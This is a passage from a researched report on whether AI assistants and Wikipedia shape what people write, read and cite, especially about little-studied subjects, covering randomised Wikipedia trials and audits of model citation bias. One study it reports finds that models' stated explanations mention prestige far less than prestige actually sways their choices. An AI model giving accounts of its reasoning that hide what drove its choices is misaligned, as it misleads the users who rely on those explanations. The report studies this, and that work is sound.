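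Over the longer term, editing does not seem to simply follow readership. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed edits to English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Editing peaked around 2007. Since then, edits to articles have fallen by about 55% and the number of people making them by about 69%, even though Wikipedia has remained one of the most visited websites in the world. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work.

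Reeves and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT changed these trends. Edits to pages where volunteers make and discuss policy fell by 22 to 25% relative to article edits immediately after the launch, but there was no lasting change in direction. Because article edits were the baseline, the test can't detect a fall in article writing. They cite Wagner and Jiang, who found a significant relationship between Wikipedia's readership and its number of contributors. This could be because readers attract writers or because good new articles attract readers.

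### Subjects with only a few writers

Every measurement so far concerns a large, busy project. There are reasons to think a dictionary that two people maintain could be either more or less resilient to a loss of readers.

Some evidence suggests that writers may keep contributing when they have fewer readers. Champion and Hill summarise research finding that volunteers' motives are mostly intrinsic, such as enjoyment or a wish to help. People who edit Wikipedia without an account can get little personal recognition, but those who kept editing also moved towards underproduced articles. When China blocked Wikipedia, the editors who most valued social benefits cut back most, so people who write for love of a language should have cut back least. Small Reddit communities gained comments as AI Overviews spread.

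The most devoted contributors may care more about recognition than others do. Champion and Hill cite a study of OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map, in which the heaviest contributors were more likely than occasional ones to want recognition from the community. They also cite an experiment by Restivo and van de Rijt on Wikipedia, in which informal awards from other users increased the output of the most active editors but not of less active ones. In both cases the recognition came from fellow volunteers. A Maricopa dictionary may have no fellow volunteers to lose, or its writers may know most of their readers by name and not care about web statistics, though both possibilities are guesses.

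A small project has fewer people to take over when a writer leaves. The Signpost warns that experienced editors who leave Wikipedia are now much harder to replace because there are so few newcomers. Reeves and colleagues cite research on Indian-language editions, where relying on a small group to run the site has caused difficulties. Neither source measures how often a subject loses its only writer, or whether a fall in visitors was the reason.

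Losing readers could do far more damage to coverage of subjects that have only one writer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each volunteer has a 20% chance of quitting in a given year, and that losing visitors raises the chance to 22%. Among 1,000 subjects with one volunteer each, the increase would leave 20 more subjects with nobody in the first year, in addition to the 200 that would have lost their writer anyway. Among 1,000 subjects with five volunteers each, who decide independently, it would leave one more subject with nobody about every five years, which is about a hundredth of the rate.

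## What the Wikipedia experiment found about scientists

Link 4 also covers research, because specialists who come across a subject less often may write less about it. The best evidence on whether an easily found text changes what specialists write comes from a Wikipedia experiment that ended years before ChatGPT was released. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Douglas Hanley, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, ran the experiment. Their paper, *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), tested whether a new Wikipedia article changes the wording of papers in chemistry journals.

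Thompson and Hanley needed an experiment because a scientific breakthrough can lead to both a Wikipedia article and a wave of papers, so a match between the two doesn't show that the article influenced the papers. Counting citations of Wikipedia wouldn't have helped either, because universities tell people not to cite it. Thompson and Hanley mention a finding that only 0.01% of scientific articles do so directly.

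### Forty-three missing articles

Thompson and Hanley collected topics from chemistry textbooks and syllabuses used at Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge, and had PhD students check which ones Wikipedia lacked. Wikipedia covered 600 of 646 advanced undergraduate topics (93%) but only 64 of 136 master's-level ones (47%). PhD students then wrote articles on 43 of the missing graduate topics, such as the synthesis of hydrastine, a plant compound, for $100 each. The articles averaged about 240 words and two or three academic references.

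The researchers chose about half of the articles at random, balancing the groups by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic. They posted these in January 2015, except for one posted earlier as a pilot, and held the others back. Wikipedia's editors accepted some of the posted articles, returned some as too technical and merged others into existing pages. The analysis treats every posted article as if its original text had stayed up, so the editors' decisions could not undo the random assignment. By February 2017, the posted articles and the pages that absorbed them had more than two million views, or over 4,400 a month each.

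### How they compared the texts

Thompson and Hanley turned each document into a list of word counts, ignoring word order, and compared the lists using a standard measure called cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a. The score is 0 if the documents share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

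Suppose the only words are "alkaloid", "catalyst" and "yield". A Wikipedia article that uses them 2, 1 and 0 times and a paper that uses them 1, 2 and 2 times have a similarity of 4/(2.24 × 3), or about 0.60. Replacing one "yield" in the paper with "alkaloid" raises the similarity to about 0.89. Real papers contain thousands of words, so any one change has very little effect. Thompson and Hanley also gave rare words more weight, since otherwise common words like "were" would dominate the score.

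The researchers compared each of the 43 articles with papers in 50 high-impact chemistry journals from the publisher Elsevier. One set of papers came out in the six months before January 2015, and the other in the six months starting three months after posting. The three-month gap gave journals some time to publish, since an Elsevier chemistry journal takes 10.6 weeks on average to put a submitted paper online.

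### The effect on wording

The paper has at least three versions, and the figures below come from the middle one, which circulated around the start of 2018. That version uses the square root of the similarity score, expressed as a percentage.

| Wikipedia articles | Average similarity to papers before | Average similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted | 11.10 | 11.15 | +0.04 |
| Held back | 11.24 | 11.16 | −0.08 |

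The journals' language moved away from the held-back articles but slightly towards the posted ones. Movement away is normal because scientists keep taking up new topics and terms. The difference between the two changes, 0.12 percentage points, is the estimated effect of posting an article and is statistically significant. In Thompson and Hanley's simulations, changing a small share of the meaningful words changed the score by almost the same amount. They therefore describe the effect as one meaningful word in about 830, or four to five words in a typical chemistry paper.

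The effect was larger for closely related papers, rising from 0.08 points at the 25th percentile of similarity to 0.18 at the 75th. In their 2019 revision, Thompson and Hanley assume that an article affects only the 4% of papers most similar to it, where they could detect a change. They estimate that each posted article influenced about 41 Elsevier papers, or about 250 papers if other publishers' journals responded in the same way.

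Most chemistry papers have the same sections, so Thompson and Hanley also compared the articles with each section separately. The effect was 0.11 points in introductions and results, and 0.09 in conclusions. It was 0.05 in methods sections, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and there was no sign of it in abstracts. The 2019 version marks the methods effect as weakly significant, but the estimate is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold. The chemists seem to have described their work and its place in the field in slightly different words, without changing their experiments. But the trial could hardly have detected new experiments, because chemists who published in mid-2015 had probably planned theirs before the articles went up.

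This leaves out much of link 4. Neglect of a research field mainly means that fewer people choose to work on it, and six months of journal wording can't show much about that choice.

Some scientists also doubt that the change in wording reflects a change in ideas. Adam Dunn, a data scientist at Macquarie University in Sydney, called the random assignment "ingenious" but thought that scientists might simply be using Wikipedia to standardise their terms (quoted in Zastrow, 2017, *Wikipedia shapes language in science papers*, a Nature news story). In their 2019 version, Thompson and Hanley defend the measure by citing patent research in which cosine similarity predicted expert judgements of how alike two inventions were well. That supports the measure for comparing whole documents, but a shift of four or five words could still be only a change in terminology.

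### Which papers gained citations

Each article cited a few papers, so the experiment also randomised which papers were cited on Wikipedia. Thompson and Hanley tracked citations of 107 of these papers for two years before and after. In the middle version, papers cited in posted articles received about 21% more citations than those cited in held-back ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly a quarter fewer citations to nearly twice as many.

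Papers that already had many citations gained significantly more from each additional view of the Wikipedia article than papers with few citations, for which the estimated benefit was close to zero. Thompson and Hanley interpret this to mean that scientists discover papers through Wikipedia but cite only those they consider important. The Matthew effect would also predict this result. If the pattern holds generally, a Wikipedia article about an obscure field would mainly help the field's best-known paper.

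The 2019 version leaves out this analysis and reports a gain of 91%, using statistical models designed for counts. The simpler model from the earlier version still gives a non-significant gain of 21%. None of the 2019 estimates controls for how often scientists cited the papers before the experiment. When Thompson and Hanley controlled for this in the middle version, the estimated effect of page views shrank by about 85% and was no longer significant. The citation gain is therefore much less certain than the change in wording.

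### One experiment, three sets of results

Thompson and Hanley posted the first version in September 2017, and most press coverage relied on it. An MIT press release, *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), reported that Wikipedia influenced one word in 300 and that the effect was stronger in developing countries, where scientists may have less access to journals. Zastrow reported the same pattern. Hanley suggested that Wikipedia could act as an equaliser for scientists with fewer resources, but the later versions of the paper contradict this.

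| Result | September 2017 | Around early 2018 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity before posting | 22.4% | 11.2% | 1.5% |
| Effect of posting, in percentage points | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Effect relative to that average | 1.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Where the effect was largest | Countries in the second-poorest quarter | Richest quarter of countries | Richest fifth of countries |
| Effect by journal | Larger in less-cited journals | No clear difference | No clear difference |
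| Citations of referenced papers | No effect found | +21%, not significant | +91% or +21%, depending on the model |

The fall in the estimated effect from 0.12 to 0.033 points seems to be mostly a change of units. The 2019 version uses the similarity score itself instead of its square root. The square root of its 1.5% average is about 12%, close to the earlier average. The relative effects also match, since a 2.2% rise in a number raises its square root by about 1.1%. The figure of one word in 830 is based on the square-root scale, and in 2019 Thompson and Hanley replaced it with the estimate of 250 papers.

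The pattern between countries reversed between versions, which a change of units can't explain. In the first version by Thompson and Hanley, the effect was 0.89 points in the second-poorest quarter of countries and 0.34 in the richest. In the middle version, it was 0.05 (not significant) and 0.22. The later versions report the new pattern without discussing the old one. None of the three versions found a detectable effect in the poorest countries, but the first two included fewer than 400 papers from that group.

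The 2019 version's explanation is that people in poor countries use Wikipedia less. Thompson and Hanley also suggest that scientists may need access to journals to benefit fully from an article, or that topics from courses at rich universities matter less elsewhere. These reasons are plausible, but the estimate reversed when the researchers revised their method, so it is weak evidence about who benefits. The average effect on wording held up better, since it was positive and significant in every version.

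### Were the topics obscure?

The chemistry topics were missing from Wikipedia, but they weren't obscure. They came from courses at famous universities, and searches of journal titles found an average of 858 articles about each posted topic and 1,934 about each held-back one. Thompson and Hanley also preferred broad topics, because narrow ones would be relevant to fewer papers, making any effect harder to detect. They saw no reason to expect a narrow topic to have a smaller effect on each related paper, but they didn't test this.

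Another part of the experiment happened to test a more obscure subject. In November 2015, Thompson and Hanley randomised 45 new articles on econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods. The articles covered topics such as the truncated normal hurdle model, and each drew about 100 views a month, less than a thirtieth of the chemistry figure. In the middle version, the estimated average effect on economics papers was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Thompson and Hanley considered the test too weak to discuss in the main text because the articles had so few readers.

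In the 2019 version, the average effect in econometrics became significant, at about 0.8% of average similarity, compared with 2.2% in chemistry. The econometrics effect was over a third the size of the chemistry effect, though the econometrics articles had only about one forty-fourth as many views. Economics journals also publish more slowly, so economists had probably finished most of the papers in the test before the Wikipedia articles appeared. It is hard to believe that so few readers produced an effect that large. It may be a chance result, and if so, there is reason for some caution about the significance tests for chemistry too.

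An article about Maricopa plurals would probably resemble the econometrics articles more than the chemistry ones. It would also have few papers to influence, because only a handful of linguists write about Maricopa.

The trial compared having an article with never having had one, so it can't show what happens when a subject loses coverage that scientists already relied on. Thompson and Hanley describe a 1991 study by Phillips and colleagues that comes closer. It used a strike at the New York Times, during which the newspaper's science journalists kept writing about papers from the New England Journal of Medicine but could not publish their stories. Papers that the Times covered in print received about 73% more citations in their first year, and the comparison with the strike period suggests that publicity caused this, not just journalists picking important papers. So missing out on publicity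 can reduce a paper's citations, at least for papers in one of the world's leading medical journals.

### What $100 bought

Thompson and Hanley compared the cost of writing an article with the cost of spreading research in the usual ways, such as conferences. The estimate in the middle version has each $100 article changing 4.7 words in each of about 85,000 papers. That works out to roughly 4,000 words per dollar, about 2,000 times as many as a dollar of ordinary spending would buy. The 2019 estimate is more modest:

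$100 / (250 × 0.033/1.48) ≈ $18

The fraction 0.033/1.48 is the relative rise in similarity, and the result is the cost of influencing one paper's worth of work. Thompson and Hanley estimate that the comparable cost for ordinary spending on spreading findings is $2,200. They assume that a grant-funded paper costs $220,000, that 1% of the money goes to spreading its findings, and that an average paper influences at most one other paper's worth of work.

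The advantage therefore fell from about 2,000 times to about 120 times between versions, and Thompson and Hanley intend the figures only as orders of magnitude. They attribute the result almost entirely to Wikipedia's reach. If influence were proportional to views, an article with the econometrics audience would cost about $800 per paper's worth of influence. That is still cheaper than $2,200, but only if there are enough related papers to influence. Programmes that pay people to write missing pages need separate evidence that the subjects benefit.

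### Tourists and judges

*Wikipedia Matters* (Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues, 2020) describes another randomised experiment on Wikipedia. In August 2014, the researchers added about two paragraphs and a photo to articles on Spanish cities. They used 60 cities with pages in Dutch, French, German and Italian, and improved each city's pages in two randomly chosen languages. Spanish hotels have to record where guests live, so the researchers could check, for example, whether more German tourists visited a city after its German page improved.

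The improved pages increased hotel nights by about 9% between May and October. The gain was about 33% for cities whose pages had been very short, and there was none for cities with well-developed pages. This is the most encouraging result from these experiments for thinly covered subjects, because a subject with almost no text may gain a lot from two paragraphs.

However, the cities were not obscure in the way Maricopa is. The researchers included only cities with complete hotel records for tourists from all four countries, which ruled out many smaller places. They also doubt that more information would draw tourists to a place without attractions.

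The experiment also tested part of the loop in reverse. The extra text increased page views by about 11%, but Hinnosaar and colleagues report that it had little effect on how much other people later added to the pages. If readers rarely become writers, the helpful loop is weak, and the harmful one might be too. Dutch Wikipedia's editors deleted all of the additions within 24 hours, so the main results come from the other three languages.

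Thompson, Luo and colleagues ran a similar trial on judges, described in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (2024). Law school staff and students summarised 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers posted a random half of the summaries on Wikipedia in 2019 and 2020. Posting a summary increased citations of the case by more than 20%, according to The Independent's *Wikipedia articles are heavily influencing judges’ decisions, study finds*. The wording of the summaries also appeared in later judgments.

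The effect appeared only in the High Court, which has a heavier caseload than the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure rely more on what is easy to find. The team chose areas of law where courts often cite decisions, so the trial provides little evidence about forgotten cases.

Neither trial shows whether one subject's gain is another's loss. Hinnosaar and colleagues expect that some of the extra tourists would otherwise have gone to other cities, but they didn't have enough data to measure how many. *How Wikipedia influences judicial behavior*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), reports that the gain was largest when a judge cited a case to support an argument. If several precedents would do equally well, a judge might choose one with a Wikipedia page over one without. That would be neglect caused by a missing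 page, although the trial did not measure it directly.

The chemistry trial shows no sign of such displacement. The language of journals moved away from the held-back articles by 0.077 points, close to the 0.074 in Thompson and Hanley's simulation of ordinary changes in scientific language. The simulation used a different set of articles, so this is only a rough check.

### From an encyclopedia to AI assistants

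These trials support the general point that people use the summary that is easiest to get, even in professions with norms against it. This probably holds for summaries from AI assistants too. Thompson and colleagues note that search engines often show text from Wikipedia in a panel beside the results, so a judge or clerk could read the summary of a case without visiting its page. An AI Overview is just as easy to read, and its wording probably has some effect on what professionals write.

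The effect of a missing page on a subject is harder to judge now that chemists can ask an AI assistant. A chemist who looked up one of the held-back topics in 2015 found no Wikipedia article and had to use a textbook, a journal or a colleague. An assistant will usually answer anyway, either from its training or from papers it finds. A good answer makes the missing page matter less than it did in 2015, but a wrong or vague one could leave the chemist worse informed than someone who found nothing. The trials compared a good summary with no summary, so they did not measure the harm a bad one does.

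A new Wikipedia page might also matter more than it used to, because developers train models on Wikipedia and assistants can retrieve its pages. Models usually recognised the computer scientists in Li's test who had a Wikipedia page, though the page may not be the reason, since people who get one tend to be notable in other ways. If a page does improve what assistants say, it would influence people who never visit Wikipedia, and page views would understate its effect.

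The citation result is the least safe to apply to AI assistants. Every reader of a Wikipedia article sees the same references, and in 2017 Wikipedia was the sixth-largest source of clicks on the permanent links that identify scholarly articles. An assistant may cite other papers or none, and what researchers then cite depends on how they use it. Thompson and Hanley could not tell whether researchers who cited a paper referenced in a Wikipedia article had read the paper itself, and the same doubt applies to papers found through assistants.

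## What researchers read and cite when they use AI

A linguist writing about how languages form plurals can now ask an AI assistant what to cite. Whether a little-known grammar of Maricopa ends up in the reference list depends on what the model suggests and what the linguist does with the suggestions. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Most of the references that models supply are famous works, but scientists who used AI seem to have read and cited slightly newer and less famous work, at least until mid-2024.

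What researchers read belongs to link 3 of the loop, and what they cite and choose to study belongs to link 4. Almost none of the evidence in this section comes from obscure fields.

### References from a model's memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the opening pages of 166 machine-learning papers, with the citation numbers but not the reference lists, and asked them to suggest a work for each number without searching the web. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the papers had actually cited. GPT-4 invented references more often where the original paper had cited a less well-known work.

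Algaba, Holst and colleagues ran a larger test across many fields in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o the title, authors and abstract of each of 10,000 journal papers and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper had. About 43% of its 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%.

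Human authors also favour famous work, but less than half as many of their references were in the top 1%. The gap remained when the researchers compared GPT-4o's suggestions with only the most cited references in each paper, and it appeared in every field, including history and philosophy. The suggestions were about as close to each paper's subject as the authors' own references, so GPT-4o was naming relevant works that were already well known.

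Newer models also tend to cite famous works. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten of them, and the median citation count of the real works they cited ranged from 359 (Kimi K2.5) to 1,132 (GPT-5 nano), compared with medians of 50 to 100 in the four fields it covered. That comparison exaggerates the models' tendency, because people's reference lists also contain more famous works than a field's average. The two models with the lowest medians invented references most often, perhaps because models recall less famous works less accurately. Between 77% and 92% of the real references were free to read online, compared with the usual 50 to 55% of published work, so a grammar that exists only in print or behind a paywall is at a further disadvantage.

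### Filling in a missing citation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared how AI models and people cite at the same point in a text. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed one citation sentence at a time. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, received the sentences on either side and had to write the missing one, naming real papers to cite in it. All the conference papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

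A second model then labelled each sentence by its purpose. Supporting citations back up the author's claim or approach, contrasting ones point to a rival method or a contrary finding, and the rest mention a work only as background. In supporting citations, the papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those humans chose, depending on the model. The gap was much smaller in contrasting citations, where Qwen and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose papers with fewer citations than the human choices.

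Human authors seem to cite less famous papers largely to argue with them or improve on them. The papers they cited to contrast with their own work had about 322 citations, compared with 583 for those they cited as support. Models cited papers for contrast less often (11 to 17% of citations, against 19% for people), and the papers they chose for this were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. In one case, the human authors had cited a study to show that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. GPT-5.1 filled the gap in the text with a sentence saying that models can show this ability, and cited a different paper.

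The models' citations favored close collaborators less than people's did. Liu and colleagues built a network of 2.1 million researchers linked by joint papers and counted the steps between citing and cited authors. The average was 3.40 steps for human citations and 3.65 to 3.89 for the models' citations. Between 7 and 10% of human citations were to the citing author or a direct co-author, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations.

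That could help an outsider whose work nobody in the author's circle has read. But in a field with a dozen specialists, close colleagues may have written most of the relevant literature, and a model that almost never suggests their papers could miss much of it. The study can't settle this, because it found a path between the authors for only about a quarter of the human citations, and researchers with few publications are the most likely to be missing from that quarter.

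The models worked from memory in the main test. Liu and colleagues repeated part of it with GPT-5.1 searching the web. Contrasting citations still made up only about 10% of its sentences, compared with 33% of the human-written sentences in that sample. Liu and colleagues did not report whether searching led the model to less famous papers, which matters more for obscure subjects.

### Choosing from a list

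An assistant that searches for papers has to choose among the results. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested this step alone in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight models 250 computer-science questions, each with ten papers to choose from. The models saw every paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, along with its authors' employers and h-indices (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). The researchers then swapped the prestige details between well-known and little-known papers but kept the titles and abstracts the same.

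The three prestigious papers in each list of ten received 52.1% of the recommendations. Their share fell to 32.5% when they carried the details of little-known papers. The share of the two little-known papers in each list rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Since the abstracts had not changed, much of the prestigious papers' advantage came from their labels. The venue had the most influence, and the authors' employers had almost none.

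After the swap, 39.2% of recommendations changed, but some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, under which the same question can get different answers. Only 40.9% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with a higher prestige score, so the models did not simply follow the labels. When a middling paper was given an elite venue and inflated numbers, models chose it 27.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the 25.6% expected by chance.

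Jinadu and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore prestige:

| Instruction | Recommendations that changed after the swap | Explanations that mentioned prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Judge only the technical contribution | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Ignore all prestige signals and judge only the abstract | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The milder instruction made no statistically significant difference overall. It seems to have backfired in the three most capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), whose combined rate of change rose by 3.9 percentage points. The stronger instruction reduced the effect in all eight models but left most of it in place. Both instructions reduced mentions of prestige in the explanations much more than they reduced its influence on the choices, so a linguist who reads a model's reasons would underestimate how much a famous journal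 influenced its choice.

This matters most for broad questions. A search for Maricopa plurals may return three relevant papers, none of them famous, so labels can't make much difference. But if the linguist asks about plurals in general, the Maricopa grammar competes with well-known surveys.

### Invented references

Researchers publish some of what models suggest without checking it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched bibliographic databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references were impossible to find even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or missing records, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, about 0.39% of references on arXiv, a large preprint server, were invented, as were 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science working papers. They estimate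 at least 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

Many invented references name invented people. When the names in invented references on arXiv matched real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. This last result differs from an earlier audit by Tian and colleagues, described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025). In that audit, differences by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in models' recommendations than in actual citations, or even slightly corrected.

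An invented reference doesn't draw readers away from a Maricopa grammar unless it replaces a real reference. But invented references can help us estimate how many real references AI models suggested. Experiments between 2023 and 2025 found that models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they suggested. If the models that arXiv authors used invented one in five, they suggested four real references for every invented one, and those real suggestions would make up about 1.6% of all references. The true share is probably higher, because authors catch some of the invented ones.

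Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references also favour prominent authors. But the people who wrote these papers had far less experience. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. Inexperienced researchers may favour prominent authors even without AI, and the comparison matched papers by date, field and reference list length but not by experience.

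### What scientists read and cited

The best evidence that AI broadens reading comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They analysed 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, along with the site that referred each reader. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, so they compared how visits from Bing and Google changed after that. Relative to visitors from Google, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were 0.18 years newer and had fewer citations.

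Kusumegi and colleagues examined the reference lists of 2.1 million preprints. They counted scientists as AI adopters from the first paper whose abstract showed statistical signs of AI writing, and compared their later references with those of similar non-adopters. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were 0.379 years newer and 2.34% less cited. These results go against the worry that AI users would all cite the same classics.

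This evidence has several limits. The researchers say they can't identify causes, since scientists chose whether to adopt AI and the method misses anyone who edits the AI's text heavily. Visits from Bing presumably include ordinary search results as well as the chatbot. The citation counts may be lower partly because the works are newer and have had less time to collect citations. Books also aren't necessarily obscure, and those on arXiv include a textbook on deep learning, a very popular subject.

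The effects are also small next to those in the audits, and a rough calculation shows how the two could fit together. Suppose that a tenth of adopters' references had come from a model's memory and were 3.6 times as highly cited as the authors' own choices would have been, which was GPT-5.1's figure for supporting citations. The typical citation count would then have risen by a factor of

3.6^0.1 ≈ 1.14

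or about 14%, but Kusumegi and colleagues measured a small fall. Either adopters took few references from models' memories, or their own searching more than made up for it.

The timing fits the first explanation. The earlier study's data end in June 2024. Zhao and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that study, found that invented references began to rise steeply in mid-2024. They suggest that AI search and research assistants, which can compile reference lists by themselves, arrived around then. The reassuring data therefore come mostly from scientists who used AI to polish their prose. It is not yet known whether people who leave the literature search to AI still cite lesser-known work.

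### The range of topics

Citations are only part of link 4. A field also shrinks when fewer people choose to work on it. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked at topics directly in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. Of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, it identified 310,957 (0.75%) that did.

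"AI" here includes much more than chatbots. The papers date from 1980 to 2025, and the most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, statistical techniques much older than ChatGPT. The researchers found consistent results for the years since 2023 but describe that part as preliminary.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Their work as a group covered a narrower range of subjects. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others from a field at random, and for each set they calculated

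c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

KE = the largest of the distances ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here p₁ to pₙ are the points representing the papers, c is their centre, and KE, the knowledge extent, is the distance from c to the farthest point. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't.

Suppose four papers lie on a flat map at (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (6, 2). Their centre is (2, 1), and their extent is the distance from there to the farthest paper, about 4.1. If nobody writes the paper at (6, 2), the extent drops to about 1.5. Because a single remote paper can set the score, the measure is sensitive to the fringes, where a niche field would be, but it is a poor guide to how many people work there. AI papers also bunched together on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers spread over subjects.

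Part of the gap between papers with and without AI may come from vocabulary. Two abstracts that both describe a neural network will score as more similar even if one is about rocks and the other about lungs. The comparison also doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers add to the literature, so the range of topics would shrink only if scientists left remote topics to write them, and the researchers did not follow individuals from topic to topic.

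Hao and colleagues found that AI use in research was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding. This differs from a gap in a chatbot's knowledge, and it might be worse for Maricopa. A linguist can train a model on billions of English sentences, but a language with a few recorded texts offers little to train on. If working with AI advances careers faster, younger linguists have a reason to choose the better-recorded language. But the study covered only natural sciences, and the researchers can't say how much of the career advantage AI caused.

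In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less change. They analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences. They measured how much the vocabulary of random pairs of papers from each year differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average barely changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

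Research in the health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022. Most of the apparent narrowing disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases from the comparison, such as those in licensing notices and author contribution statements. Journals had standardised these sections, which made the papers look more alike.

This is good evidence against a sudden general narrowing, but the loss of a small field would change the yearly average too little to detect. Suppose a field produces one paper in 10,000 and then vanishes. Only about one random pair in 5,000 would have included one of its papers. If those pairs scored 1 and the rest averaged 0.95, the yearly average would fall by 0.00001, which is less than the measurement error.

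### The same argument about online journals

Scholars had a similar dispute when journals moved online. For *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans, who also co-wrote the Nature paper on AI, analysed 34 million articles. As more back issues became available online, authors cited newer articles and fewer different ones. Evans attributed this to how people find articles: those who leaf through printed volumes come across things they weren't looking for, while those who search and follow links quickly arrive at what everyone else is reading.

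Larivière, Gingras and Archambault disagreed with Evans in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007* (2009), finding that citations across all papers were becoming more dispersed. Both results could be right, because Evans asked what changed as journals came online, while the reply measured the overall trend, which also reflects anything else that affects citing. Longer reference lists, for example, have room for less famous work. Bekkerman and colleagues report that the average number of references per paper has kept growing, although it seems to be levelling off in computer science and physics.

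### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement about AI comes from what each study compared.

| Work | Who made the choice | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues | GPT-4o, from memory | References in the real papers | Over 60% of real suggestions in the top 1% by citations |
| Liu and colleagues | Six models, mainly from memory | Human citations at the same point | Up to 4.5 times as highly cited |
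| Jinadu and colleagues | Eight models, from a list of ten | The same papers with other prestige details | Famous papers lost much of their advantage |
| Zhao and colleagues | Authors whose papers contain invented references | Similar papers | More references to prominent authors |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Scientists who write with AI | Similar scientists who do not | Slightly newer and less cited references |
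| Hao and colleagues | Scientists who use AI in their research | Papers without AI | A range of topics 4.63% narrower |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | All authors | Earlier years | Little change after 2022 |

Without search, models mostly suggest famous papers. As with questions about people, searching should help obscure work more when the question is specific than when it is open-ended. Algaba and colleagues expect search-based tools to change citing habits hardly more than earlier academic search engines did. They also expect scientists to rely increasingly on what models learned in training, which looks less likely now that assistants routinely search.

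People also filter what models give them. A specialist in Maricopa knows the dozen relevant works and will notice if a model's list omits the grammar, so the model's bias toward famous papers should have little effect on how specialists cite one another. A linguist writing a general survey of plurals doesn't know those works and is more likely to accept the list. Small fields may therefore lose citations mainly from outsiders, who are also the most likely to bring in new students and collaborators. Liu and colleagues separated citations within a research field from those between fields, but they compared only how closely the authors were connected, not how well known the cited works were.

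## Small languages and machine-translated text

The most concrete account of the loop is about languages. Translation software trained on little text in a language makes mistakes in it, people publish the output on Wikipedia, and developers train the next software on Wikipedia. This version mostly skips links 3 and 4, because it can happen even if nobody stops reading or writing, as long as people add bad text faster than speakers can correct it.

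### Why Wikipedia matters so much

Developers who want text in a small language usually start by crawling the web and sorting the pages by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes one such collection, with 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. For 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This count combines the two sources, so it overstates Wikipedia's own share, and for some languages a translated Bible is almost the only text. Many of the smaller collections contain fewer than 20 documents.

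*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) reports that the same collection has 15 million words of Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. The equivalent English collection has 18.5 trillion words, more than a million for every Upper Sorbian one.

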